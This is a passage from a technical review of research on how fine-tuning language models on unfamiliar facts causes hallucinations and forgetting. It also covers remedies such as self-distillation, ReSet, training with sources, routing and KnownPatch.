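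None of these explanations identifies which part of training caused a change. A released assistant typically differs from its base model by several steps, which may include supervised fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning and safety training. For InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning reduced invention and a later step increased it again. Comparing only the base and final models would have missed this reversal. Such a comparison also could not detect context-parametric inversion, which happens within a single stage.

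The label "base model" is not entirely reliable either. The base models that Han and colleagues tested already treated user and assistant turns differently, which suggests that they had learned something about conversation before any official instruction tuning. Developers can make the comparison cleaner by releasing a model from every stage of training, as the makers of OLMo-3 did. The developers of most leading proprietary models have not released the base versions, so outside researchers cannot make the comparison.

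## Factual errors after fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

People also ask assistants questions without supplying a source. Faithfulness doesn't apply to these answers, but they can still be false. Researchers studying this problem use "hallucination" to mean false statements about the world, so their work concerns factuality.

Fine-tuning might cause factual errors because someone other than the model wrote the training answers, which may contain facts the model doesn't know. Training teaches the model to give these facts a high probability anyway. Several researchers, including John Schulman in a 2023 talk, suspected that this teaches a model to assert things it has no basis for.

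Two papers from early 2024 gave some support to this suspicion. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions and made B or C the answer to every unfamiliar one. The less familiar a test question was, the more evenly the model split its probability between B and C. When they labelled unfamiliar quiz questions "I don't know" instead, the model gave that reply to unfamiliar test questions. A model's guesses thus resemble the answers it was trained to give to questions it could not answer.

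*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) examines where wrong phrases in fine-tuned models' answers come from. In one case, a model answering a question about the largest and shortest words in English reused material from training examples about a basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Human evaluators traced 87% of 1,000 wrong phrases to related training examples when fine-tuning had changed all the weights, but only 13.9% of 500 phrases when it had used LoRA. These figures depend on the evaluators' judgement of which examples were related.

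### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Testing the suspicion directly requires knowing which training facts the model could already recall. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) developed a method called SliCK to sort these facts. They used the base version of Google's PaLM 2-S and questions about people, places and works, each with one short answer.

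They asked the model each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples of the same kind of question. For every prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, which makes 170 answers per question. Four categories follow from how often those answers were right:

| Category | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
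|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right with all ten prompts | Any result | 24% |
| Maybe known | Right with some prompts | Any result | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Right at least once | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

For example, the model always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind, but it never placed Benedict in Hubbard County. The unknown category seems reliable, since even after fine-tuning no model answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

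### Errors grow as the model learns unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 questions and answers, varying the share of unknown facts from none to all. They trained the model for 50 epochs (passes through the data). No person, place or work appeared in both the training and the test questions, so the model had to answer the test questions from what it had learned before fine-tuning.

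The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. With further training, the model learned the unknown facts and its test accuracy fell. On a dataset with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, accuracy dropped from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 epochs. Removing the unknown facts prevented most of the decline, so prolonged training alone does not explain it.

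A linear regression summarises the pattern:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here |D| is the size of the training set, and each N is the number of examples of that kind that the model has learned so far. When half the examples in a dataset are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4 points, close to the observed drop. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy across datasets and epochs.

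The clearest sign that the model was losing knowledge is that, when it was fine-tuned only on unknown facts, its accuracy on highly known test facts fell from 95.6% at the best epoch to 55.8% at the end. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from training, such as who wrote a book, but by less than half as much.

These results suggest three precautions: stopping training early, leaving out unknown facts, or changing their answers to "I don't know". A model trained on the changed answers was right on 61.8% of the questions it chose to answer, both at its best epoch and after 50 epochs. It avoided many errors but also gave fewer correct answers. At its best epoch, it answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% for ordinary training.

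Training only on the best-known facts also hurts performance. A model trained only on highly known facts scored 40.5% overall, while one trained only on maybe-known facts scored 43.6%, mostly because it did better on other maybe-known facts. Fine-tuning seems to teach a model to retrieve facts it recalls unreliably, and very easy examples give it little practice at this.

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, on short questions. They note that a long answer would be harder to classify as familiar or unfamiliar because it can contain both kinds of fact. Even so, they report that Meta took such findings into account for Llama 3 by matching the model's instruction data to what it had learned in pretraining.

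### A fifteen-point loss on newer models

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (April 2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models and looked for ways to prevent the damage. They treat the damage as forgetting and define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

Kaplan and colleagues trained their main model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and kept other highly known facts for testing. Accuracy on the test facts rose to 93% in the first epoch or two, as the model learned the question format. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once the model had learned them. When they trained on the known facts alone, test accuracy stayed at about 96%.

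Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, ending 11 to 12 points below the versions trained only on known facts. Accuracy fell more on facts that the models knew less well. In the small Qwen model, accuracy on maybe-known facts fell from about 64% to 43%.

Training only on known facts also did harm, cutting the small model's accuracy on weakly known facts from about 15% to 5%, which is lower than after ordinary training. The stability that Kaplan and colleagues report therefore applies to facts the model already recalled reliably. Together with Gekhman and colleagues' results for maybe-known facts, this drop suggests that a filter should not remove every fact the model doesn't recall reliably.

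### Training only part of the model

If the harm comes from learning new facts, a developer who doesn't need them can try to block them. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Earlier research had linked the feed-forward part to the storage of facts. Kaplan and colleagues froze one part and trained the other, with these results for Qwen 2.5-1.5B:

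| Weights trained | Unknown facts learned | Known facts in training | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, without unknown facts | n/a | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training attention alone taught the model the question format and kept its held-out knowledge almost intact, but the model learned practically none of the new facts. It also did slightly worse on the known facts it trained on. The loss of held-out knowledge seems to depend on how much the model learns, regardless of which weights are trained. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only some of the feed-forward weights, the model learned 24% of the unknown facts and scored 88.3% on held-out ones, between the two extremes.

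The method is less dependable for larger models. Kaplan and colleagues report that training all the attention weights was not enough to protect the two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had to train only one set of these weights, such as those that produce the attention keys. A developer would have to find the right restriction for each model.

### Self-distillation

Sometimes the new facts are the purpose of the training. For this case, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from its own earlier predictions. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy as the teacher. They then trained the model (the student) on known and unknown facts together with the loss

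$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{distill}}(\theta;\theta_i)$$

The student's weights are θ and the teacher's are θ_i, where *i* is the number of epochs before the copy. L_task is the ordinary loss for predicting the training answer, and λ sets how much the second term counts. That term is

$$L_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim B}\left[\frac{\tau^2}{|M(y)|}\sum_{j\in M(y)} \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\tfrac{z_{\theta_i,j}}{\tau}\right)\Big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\tfrac{z_{\theta,j}}{\tau}\right)\right)\right]$$

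*x* is a question, *y* its answer and B the current batch of training examples. M(*y*) is the set of non-padding token positions, and dividing by its size gives an average per token. At each position *j*, the teacher and the student produce logits *z*, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The temperature τ controls how sharp those probabilities are, and values below 1 give more weight to the most likely tokens. The factor τ² keeps the size of the term comparable when τ changes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as the student's move away from the teacher's. Kaplan and colleagues set λ to 1 and τ to 0.5.

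At first sight the two terms conflict, because the teacher doesn't know the new facts. A simplified calculation shows how the student can learn them anyway. Suppose the training data places an invented city in Greece, while the teacher gives Italy a probability of 0.6, Spain 0.3 and Greece 0.1. With λ and τ both equal to 1, the probabilities that minimise the combined loss are the average of the teacher's prediction and certainty about Greece:

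| Answer | Teacher | Ordinary training aims for | Self-distillation aims for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Italy | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Spain | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Greece becomes the most likely answer, but the student still gives Italy twice the probability of Spain, as the teacher does. The update therefore changes the student's predictions less than ordinary training would, which pushes the probability of every other answer towards zero.

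In the experiment, the student learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary training. Its accuracy on held-out facts ended at 90.8%, about 2 points below the peak. Among the methods that restrict the weights, LoRA did best, with a held-out accuracy of 83.4%, and it learned as many new facts as ordinary training.

That result qualifies the favorable findings on LoRA from Ghosh and colleagues, who concluded that it teaches a model little beyond how to begin a response. They trained for three epochs, whereas Kaplan and colleagues trained until the model had learned the facts. LoRA may protect knowledge partly because the model learns slowly with it. If so, longer training would weaken the protection.

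A teacher copied from the model before any fine-tuning gave the worst held-out accuracy, probably because it held the student back from learning the question format. Teachers copied after the first epoch had already begun to forget.

### A test on ordinary instruction data

Real instruction data seldom consists of isolated facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca. They measured stored knowledge with 229 questions on facts the model knew well, and instruction following with AlpacaEval, in which a model judge compares each response with a reference response. The score is the percentage of responses the judge prefers, with a tie counting as half.

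| Training | AlpacaEval | Factual accuracy at the end | Points from peak | Points from own start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% | n/a | n/a |
| Standard | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 | −2.6 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 | +3.1 |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 | +4.3 |

The 7.4-point fall overstates how much factual accuracy the model lost through instruction tuning, because it is measured from a peak. Standard training raised accuracy to 86.9% in the third epoch, then lowered it to 2.6 points below the base model, a loss of about six of the 229 questions. The other two methods never reached that peak.

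Stopping after the third epoch would therefore have preserved more factual accuracy than either remedy. But instruction following, as measured by AlpacaEval, was best after the fourth epoch, when accuracy had dropped to 80.3%, slightly below the base model. A developer who chose the version with the best AlpacaEval score would have lost the whole gain in accuracy. Similarly, in Goyal and colleagues' experiments, context reliance declined while the benchmark average was still rising.

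The AlpacaEval scores don't show that self-distillation makes a model better at following instructions. The test used 200 instructions, so self-distillation's lead of 1.8 points amounts to about four responses, and the base model's own score varied between 37.8% and 39.8% when Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test. Self-distillation seems to have done no obvious harm. Training only attention probably did some harm, though the model still scored 47.2%, well above the base model.

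### Habit, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations for why learning where one town is can make a model forget where another is. The model may learn to answer whether or not it has the relevant fact, because training rewards an answer every time. It may run out of capacity, so that new facts displace old ones. Or new facts may interfere with old ones about similar things, because the model represents them in similar ways.

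To separate these explanations, the researchers taught the model about invented places and the countries they were in. Some places had name-like labels made from pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions, countries and training method were the same for both, and the model learned all the new facts with either kind of label. If a general habit of answering caused the errors, both kinds of label should do equal harm. If a shortage of capacity caused them, the harm should grow with the number of facts, whatever the labels.

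Neither prediction held. With a million name-like places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With random identifiers it never fell by more than 4 points, even at a million. Kaplan and colleagues then replaced one or two pieces of each name-like label with pieces of random identifiers, and measured how similar the base model's representations of the labels were to those of real cities:

| Label, with 10,000 places of each kind | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy (points) |
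|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Forgetting increased steadily with similarity, which existed before any fine-tuning. Replacing the countries with invented names or random codes made almost no difference, which suggests that the place names caused the interference.

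Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. It stores each fact as a link between a key *k*, the internal representation of the subject, and an output direction *u* for the answer. One training step on a new subject *n* with answer *a* changes the score of any answer *y* for an old subject *h* by

$$\delta_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_n, k_h\rangle$$

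where η is the learning rate and ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The first product determines which answers gain and lose. The second is the overlap between the two keys, and it determines how much of the change reaches the old fact. Suppose learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises Greece by 3 points relative to Italy for Bergadena itself. If Milan's key overlaps with Bergadena's by 0.7, Greece gains 2.1 points on Italy for Milan too. If Italy had led by only 1 point, the model now places Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, the gain would be 0.3 and Milan would stay in Italy.

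The derivation assumes that the keys stay fixed during training, but Kaplan and colleagues found that the representations of held-out places moved, and moved furthest when the new labels were name-like. They use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, which it does correctly. The formula also suggests why self-distillation succeeds where a general penalty on weight changes fails, since the interference appears in the answer scores that self-distillation constrains.

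This is strong evidence that interference is the main cause of forgetting in this setting, but weaker evidence against the habit of answering as a cause. A model could learn to guess whenever it sees an unfamiliar name and still not apply that habit to ordinary questions after training on strings of random characters. Kaplan and colleagues also used only one kind of question here, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found worse performance on questions quite different from those in training. They attributed this to a habit of giving ungrounded answers.

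The two explanations may apply to different questions. Kang and colleagues studied what a model says when it doesn't know the answer, and the form of the training answers clearly matters there. Interference explains why a model makes errors about facts it used to know. A developer may need to deal with both problems, and self-distillation has so far been shown to work only against forgetting.

### What this means for answers drawn from a source

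None of these experiments gave the model a source when testing it, so they do not show that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts makes a model less faithful to sources. A model that has forgotten when the Forth Bridge opened can still take the year from an article in its prompt. Gekhman and colleagues distinguish factual errors from contradictions of a supplied text and study only factual errors, and Ghosh and colleagues left retrieved passages out of their work.

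Forgetting might even make the model rely more on its context, because a weaker memory interferes less with the source. But a habit of asserting things without a basis would make the model more likely to add an unsupported date to a summary. It is unknown which effect is larger. An experimenter could find out by asking about the same facts before and after fine-tuning, without a source, with a source that agrees with the model's memory, and with one that contradicts it. The experimenter could also have the model summarize articles that omit those facts, to see whether it adds more facts of its own after fine-tuning.

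Source-dependent data should keep some unfamiliar facts, because when the passage contains the fact, the model can lower its loss by reading instead of memorising or guessing. Goyal and colleagues found that context reliance held up best when they removed examples whose answers were easy to predict without the source. Many of the remaining examples would probably count as unknown under SliCK, which also tests the model without a source. Filtering out unknown facts to protect stored knowledge could therefore discard the examples that best teach a model to use its source.

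Fine-tuning also risks causing factual errors when a developer writes answers from documents and then trains the model on those answers without the documents. Gekhman and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which training on answers written with retrieved texts made a model less factual than training on answers it had produced on its own. They suggest that the retrieved texts had introduced new facts. Even if such answers are faithful to their documents, training on them without the documents exposes the model to unfamiliar facts.

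Self-distillation doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. It keeps the student close to the teacher, so it may preserve the teacher's habits in using sources, whether good or bad. Reliance on context can begin to fall early in instruction tuning, so a teacher saved after a full epoch might already rely on context less than it did earlier. Other methods work on the training data. KnownPatch adjusts when known facts appear during training, while NOVA and UNIT filter or label unfamiliar material.

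## Mixing, separating and reordering the training data

A model trained on one kind of data tends to forget what it learned from the other, so the obvious remedy is to train it on both at once. Wu and colleagues tested data mixing on Vicuna-7B by combining their instruction-following and source-dependent data, repeating examples from the smaller datasets until each dataset contributed equally.

Fine-tuning on source-dependent data alone had lowered Vicuna's instruction-following score from 0.79 to 0.49. With the mixture the score was 0.75, so mixing avoided nearly nine-tenths of the drop. The mixed model was also almost as faithful to its sources as the model trained only on source-dependent data. It scored 0.80 on abstractive tasks, compared with 0.82 for the source-trained model, and both scored 0.92 on extractive tasks. When asked for a sentence about a baby duck, the mixed model again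 wrote about a fluffy bird waddling after its parents, whereas the source-trained model had given a dictionary definition.

Most of the conflict in the two-stage experiments therefore came from training on one kind of data at a time. The remaining gap of 0.04 on open requests may be a real effect of training one model on both kinds, but it is small for a score based on 300 requests, and Wu and colleagues report the average of three runs without saying how much the runs varied. They describe mixing as far from the ideal outcome, which seems harsh given these figures.

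The experiment favored mixing in some ways. Vicuna had already learned to converse from ShareGPT, which was also in the mixture, so part of the training repeated what it had already learned. The two kinds of prompt were also easy to tell apart, because every source-dependent prompt contained passages and one of three fixed instructions, while open requests came with no source. A model could do well by learning to stay close to the passages when there were some and to converse when there were none. None of the tests required both skills in one response, as a request for a friendly letter based strictly on an attached report would.

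The proportions of a mixture also depend on whether one counts examples or response tokens. Three of the four datasets here are source-dependent (treating the instruction collections as one), so they supply three-quarters of the examples. But instruction-following responses average 305 tokens, while the averages for the other three datasets add up to only 105. Instruction-following data therefore makes up about three-quarters of the response tokens, over which the loss is summed. Copying the ratio of examples but using longer summaries would produce a quite different mixture.

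### ReSet

To improve on mixing, Wu and colleagues developed ReSet (Rejection Sampling for Continued Self-instruction Tuning), which trains the mixed model further on the best of its own answers. It has five steps:

1. Take the mixed model and a random sample of the prompts it trained on.
2. Have the model answer each prompt several times under different sampling settings. One round gives seven answers per prompt.
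3. Score every answer for task performance, and for either instruction following or faithfulness, depending on which kind of dataset the prompt came from.
4. Keep the answer with the highest combined score.
5. Train the mixed model on the kept answers for one epoch at a slightly lower learning rate.

The final training set has 8,000 examples, 2,000 from each dataset, which is less than 1% of the data used for mixing.

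The sampling settings are the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, and top-k, which limits its choice to the *k* most likely ones. Wu and colleagues varied one at a time. They report holding the temperature at 0 while they varied *k*, but at that temperature a model always picks the most likely token, whatever *k* is. If they did so, the seven answers would be identical, and any useful variety must have come from the rounds that varied the temperature.

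The combined score is

$$\text{score} = s_{\text{task}} + 2\,(I_{\text{instr}}\,s_{\text{instr}} + I_{\text{faith}}\,s_{\text{faith}})$$

Here *s*_task is the match with the reference answer, *s*_instr is the judge's rating and *s*_faith is the faithfulness score. For an instruction-following prompt, I_instr is 1 and I_faith is 0, and the values are swapped for a source-dependent prompt.

Suppose the model has written two summaries of an article. The first overlaps little with the reference summary (0.30) but is well supported by the article (0.90), and the second overlaps more (0.45) but has less support (0.70):

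| Candidate | Task | Faithfulness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 + 2(0.90) = 2.10 |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.45 + 2(0.70) = 1.85 |

ReSet keeps the first. With these weights, a gain of 0.1 in faithfulness makes up for a loss of up to 0.2 in overlap. Because the two indicators are never both 1, an answer can't earn credit both for being faithful and for responding well to an open request.

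A variant called ReSet-S samples twice as many answers, uses the weaker ChatGPT instead of GPT-4 to rate instruction following, and keeps only 2,000 examples. Wu and colleagues suggest that a weaker judge recognises fewer good answers, so those it rates highly may be better. That does not follow, since a weaker judge may also rate bad answers highly.

### What ReSet improved

Wu and colleagues compared the two versions with mixing alone, and also trained the original Vicuna directly on the 8,000 ReSet examples:

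| Training | CNN/Daily Mail | MS MARCO | WikiSum | Abstractive average | Extractive average | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Vicuna-7B) | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Source-dependent data only | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Mixing | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| ReSet examples only | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
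| Mixing, then ReSet | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.85 (as printed) | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Mixing, then ReSet-S | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Faithfulness improved without any loss on open requests. The gains of 0.01 and 0.02 in instruction following are too small to count as improvements.

The paper's headline figures make the effect look larger than it was overall, because each is that version's largest relative gain on a single dataset. ReSet's 18.8% gain is on WikiSum (0.80 to 0.95), and ReSet-S's 31.3% gain is on CNN/Daily Mail (0.67 to 0.88). Neither version made much difference on MS MARCO. Averaged over the three abstractive datasets, the gain for ReSet-S is 15%.

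In the preprint's table, the three scores for mixing followed by ReSet average 0.88, but the printed average is 0.85. The difference affects the ranking, because at 0.85 the full method would be slightly less faithful on abstractive tasks than training on the ReSet examples alone. The 18.8% headline gain matches the WikiSum score in that row, which suggests that the average is the mistake, but anyone quoting the average should check it against the published version. The paper also calls the cut from 8,000 examples to 2,000 "three-fold", when it is four-fold, and Wu and colleagues repeat this error in the abstract published at EMNLP.

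"Dancing in Chains" concludes from ReSet-S that data quality matters more than quantity. But ReSet-S changed the number of answers sampled, the judge and the size of the training set at the same time. The smaller set may have done better because each kept answer was the best of a larger number, and 8,000 answers chosen the same way might have done better still.

The main weakness of the evaluation is that the same scores are used to select answers and to test the model. For long answers, the faithfulness score is SummaC-ZS, which gives higher scores to sentences copied from the source. Choosing the highest-scoring answers could therefore teach the model to copy more, which would raise its test score even if it made no fewer unsupported claims. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the model could overfit to these scores, and they point to gains on datasets it had not trained on. Those gains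 show that the improvement carries over to new texts, but they used the same scorer there. Human readers would have to count the unsupported claims to establish whether the model makes fewer of them.

There are also reasons to think part of the gain is real. Reference summaries can contain unsupported additions, as in XSum, and ReSet replaces these summaries with answers that the source appears to support. The answers also come from the model itself, so training on them should change its behaviour less than training on someone else's writing, as in self-distillation. Wu and colleagues did not report training the mixed model on 8,000 of its own answers chosen at random, which would show how much the selection contributes.

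Training the original Vicuna on only the ReSet examples worked nearly as well as the full procedure, with an instruction-following score of 0.73. The mixing stage was still needed, because the mixed model had written the answers in those examples. But the result shows that a few thousand well-chosen examples can pass on most of what the mixed model had learned from several hundred thousand.

### The same examples with and without their sources

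Lee and colleagues come closer than Wu and colleagues to isolating the effect of the source. They took about 29,000 instruction examples from Self-RAG, a dataset that attaches relevant passages to individual sentences of the responses. They trained one version of each base model with the passages and another without them, and then tested both versions on questions that came with sources. These are the average scores over 11 datasets, and the scores on one of them, NQ-Conflict, whose sources contradict common knowledge:

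| Base model | Average, trained without sources | Average, trained with sources | NQ-Conflict, without | NQ-Conflict, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

Training with sources raised the average by 5.5 points, and the gain was much larger when the source contradicted what the model was likely to know. A few scores fell. Qwen, for example, dropped from 60.0 to 54.2 on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages.

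For most of these datasets, a response counts as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it. The scores therefore measure whether the model found the answer in the source, but adding unsupported claims to the right answer doesn't lower them.

Lee and colleagues also recorded which part of the text received the most attention for each token of an answer. The source received the most attention for 60.6% of tokens in the model trained with sources, compared with 23.6% in the model trained without them, which attended more to its own earlier words. They then compared each model's internal states with and without a source in the prompt. The average similarity was 0.83 for the model trained without sources and 0.55 for the model trained with them, so adding a source changed the processing of the model trained with sources far more.

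Excluding the source passages from the loss made as much difference as including them in the training data. Lee and colleagues normally excluded them. When they included the passages in the loss, Llama 3.1's average score fell from 61.5 to 55.9, below the 57.7 it reached when trained without any sources, and its NQ-Conflict score fell from 72.3 to 47.0. They suggest that predicting the passages leads the model to memorise their content, while predicting only the response teaches it to use them. Adding source-dependent data but leaving the sources in the loss could therefore make a model worse at using sources than it was before.

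On seven general benchmarks of reasoning and language understanding, the two versions of Llama 3.1 scored almost the same (68.4 with sources and 68.2 without). These benchmarks have short fixed answers and do not measure how well a model would write a letter or obey a formatting rule. Lee and colleagues did find that the model trained with sources did worse on factual questions when the prompt gave it no source. This trade-off between using a source and using stored knowledge is related to, but different from, the one between faithfulness and instruction following.

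Training models to rely on supplied text may also make them rely more on supplied images. Lee and colleagues gave the same image training to models first trained with text sources and models first trained without them, then asked both for detailed captions. The models trained with sources scored about two points higher for accuracy and coverage. For a picture of an arcade machine with nobody in it, the model trained without sources described two people standing nearby, while the other described the machine's buttons. The difference between the models grew towards the end of long captions, where there is more opportunity to invent details. This result may be the most relevant to long summaries, because the evaluation split each response into separate claims and checked each one.

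### Training on false facts

If training with sources teaches a model to read instead of memorise, the model should learn less of the content of its training data. To test this, Lee and colleagues created a second version of the dataset with false facts. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a plausible wrong answer and an encyclopedia-style passage of about 100 words supporting it. For true-or-false questions, the researchers reversed the answer. They then asked GPT-4o, in a fresh conversation, which answer the passage supported, and kept the example only if it picked the false one. More than 95% of the examples passed.

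Four models were trained, one for each combination of true or false facts, with or without supporting sources. Each was tested on both sets of facts, again with and without sources. The model trained on false facts without sources memorised many of them and lost much of its original knowledge. The model trained on the same false facts with sources memorised fewer and kept more of its original knowledge. When the test prompt contained a source, the models trained with sources did better, whether the source was true or false.

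This result suggests that unfamiliar facts harm stored knowledge less when they appear in source-dependent data than when they appear in instruction-following data. However, Lee and colleagues tested only whether the false facts replaced the corresponding true ones. They did not test whether the model also became worse on unrelated facts, as the models of Gekhman and Kaplan did.

The models trained with sources were also better at repeating false information from the sources they were given, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge as a risk.

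### One mixed model or two separate ones

Since each kind of training has a drawback, Lee and colleagues tried two ways of combining them. First, they mixed examples with and without sources in one training set of fixed size and varied the share with sources from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. A larger share generally improved performance when the test prompt contained a source and slightly reduced it when the prompt did not. A share near 50% gave the best balance between the two kinds of prompt.

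This figure can't be applied directly to mixing datasets like those that Wu and colleagues used. Lee and colleagues kept the same kinds of requests and responses throughout their sweep and changed only the share of examples with passages, so their ratio of examples is also roughly the ratio of response tokens. The best ratio will also depend on how many examples need their sources. Goyal and colleagues found that models can learn to ignore a source that repeats what they already know, so including passages in half the examples might achieve little if those passages are redundant.

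The second method keeps two models, one trained with sources and one without, and sends each prompt to one of them. The rule is simply whether the prompt contains a source. Over nine datasets, tested both with and without sources, this routing scored 56.7 on average, compared with 55.6 for the single mixed model. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with LoRA:

| Setup (Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA) | Average over nine datasets |
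|---|---|
| Trained without sources | 50.2 |
| Trained with sources | 52.9 |
| One model trained on both | 53.0 |
| Routing between the first two | 54.5 |

With LoRA, mixing was hardly better on average than training only on examples with sources, though it performed more evenly across the two kinds of prompt. Routing did better because each prompt went to the model that suited it. LoRA also makes routing practical, since a developer can keep one copy of the base model and switch between two small sets of added weights.

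An advantage of 1.1 or 1.5 points is modest, and the tests made routing easy. Every source in the prompts was meant to help with the question, so the presence of a source was a nearly perfect signal for choosing the model. The signal is less reliable in ordinary use, where a user may paste an article and ask for a poem inspired by it, or a search tool may retrieve five irrelevant pages. The simple rule would send both prompts to the model that relies most on its sources. Lee and colleagues also found that this model's lead over the other shrank as the number of retrieved passages grew towards 20, possibly because irrelevant passages misled it more. They suggest training a router to decide when a source would help.

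Routing also solves an easier problem than the one in the two-stage experiments. It can send a request to either a faithful model or a conversational one, but it can't make either model good at requests that need both faithfulness and conversational ability.

### Putting familiar facts last

Developers can also keep the same mixture and change its order. The data a model trains on last strongly influences its behavior, and this caused the damage in the two-stage experiments. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents KnownPatch, a method that uses the same effect to repair damage by placing a small number of examples with facts the model already knows at the end of training. KnownPatch targets factual errors in answers given without a source.

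To control what the model knew, the researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of them, which made those facts familiar, and left out the other 1,000 so that they stayed unfamiliar. They set aside half of the familiar people for testing, then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about the other half and the unfamiliar people.

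When all the birth years in the fine-tuning data were unfamiliar, accuracy on familiar birth years was 25.2%, compared with 54.9% for a model fine-tuned only on familiar facts. Accuracy on the other three kinds of fact fell by about 3 points at most. The harm was greatest when the data had no familiar examples of a kind of fact. For example, a small number of unfamiliar birth years did much more damage without familiar ones than alongside them.

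This is a problem for developers who try to filter out unfamiliar facts. In an earlier version of the paper, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that any filter will miss a few unfamiliar facts, and that these can still cause serious errors. KnownPatch needs only a small set of facts that the model clearly knows, which is much easier to find than every unfamiliar fact.

Moving the unfamiliar facts to an earlier stage does not solve the problem either. Dang and colleagues taught them in a further round of pretraining. When the model took few training steps, the damage was fairly mild, and accuracy on familiar birth years was 56.0% instead of 65.5%. When they reduced the batch size to one, so that the model took many more steps, accuracy was 1.9% instead of 41.9%.

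### How the patch works

The proposed explanation is that the model attends less to the name in the question. To answer when Darreus Hsiao was born, the model has to use the name, because the rest of the question is the same for everyone. Dang and colleagues measured how much attention the name received as the model began its answer, averaged over layers 12 to 24 of 28. As the share of unfamiliar facts in training rose, both attention to the name and accuracy fell. A model that attends mostly to "When was … born?" can produce a plausible year, but it has little information about whose birth year to give.

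To test whether the loss of attention causes the errors, the researchers added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to what it had been before training. This substantially reduced errors on the kind of fact with unfamiliar examples and on a separate set of real-world questions. But it also lowered accuracy by 3.67% and attention to the name by 9.21% in a model trained only on familiar facts, because such training normally increases that attention. The experiment supports the explanation but doesn't fully prove it, because the penalty restricts everything the attention layers do, not just their attention to names.

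KnownPatch is meant to restore attention to the name. The researchers trained the model first only on unfamiliar facts and then on familiar ones, which made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the total. For comparison, they trained one model on the same examples in random order and another on an equally large set of familiar facts. With 20% familiar facts at the end, accuracy was close to that of the model trained only on familiar facts, and slightly higher on the real-world questions. Even with 5%, the model did clearly better than the one trained on the shuffled data. Attention to the names also recovered.

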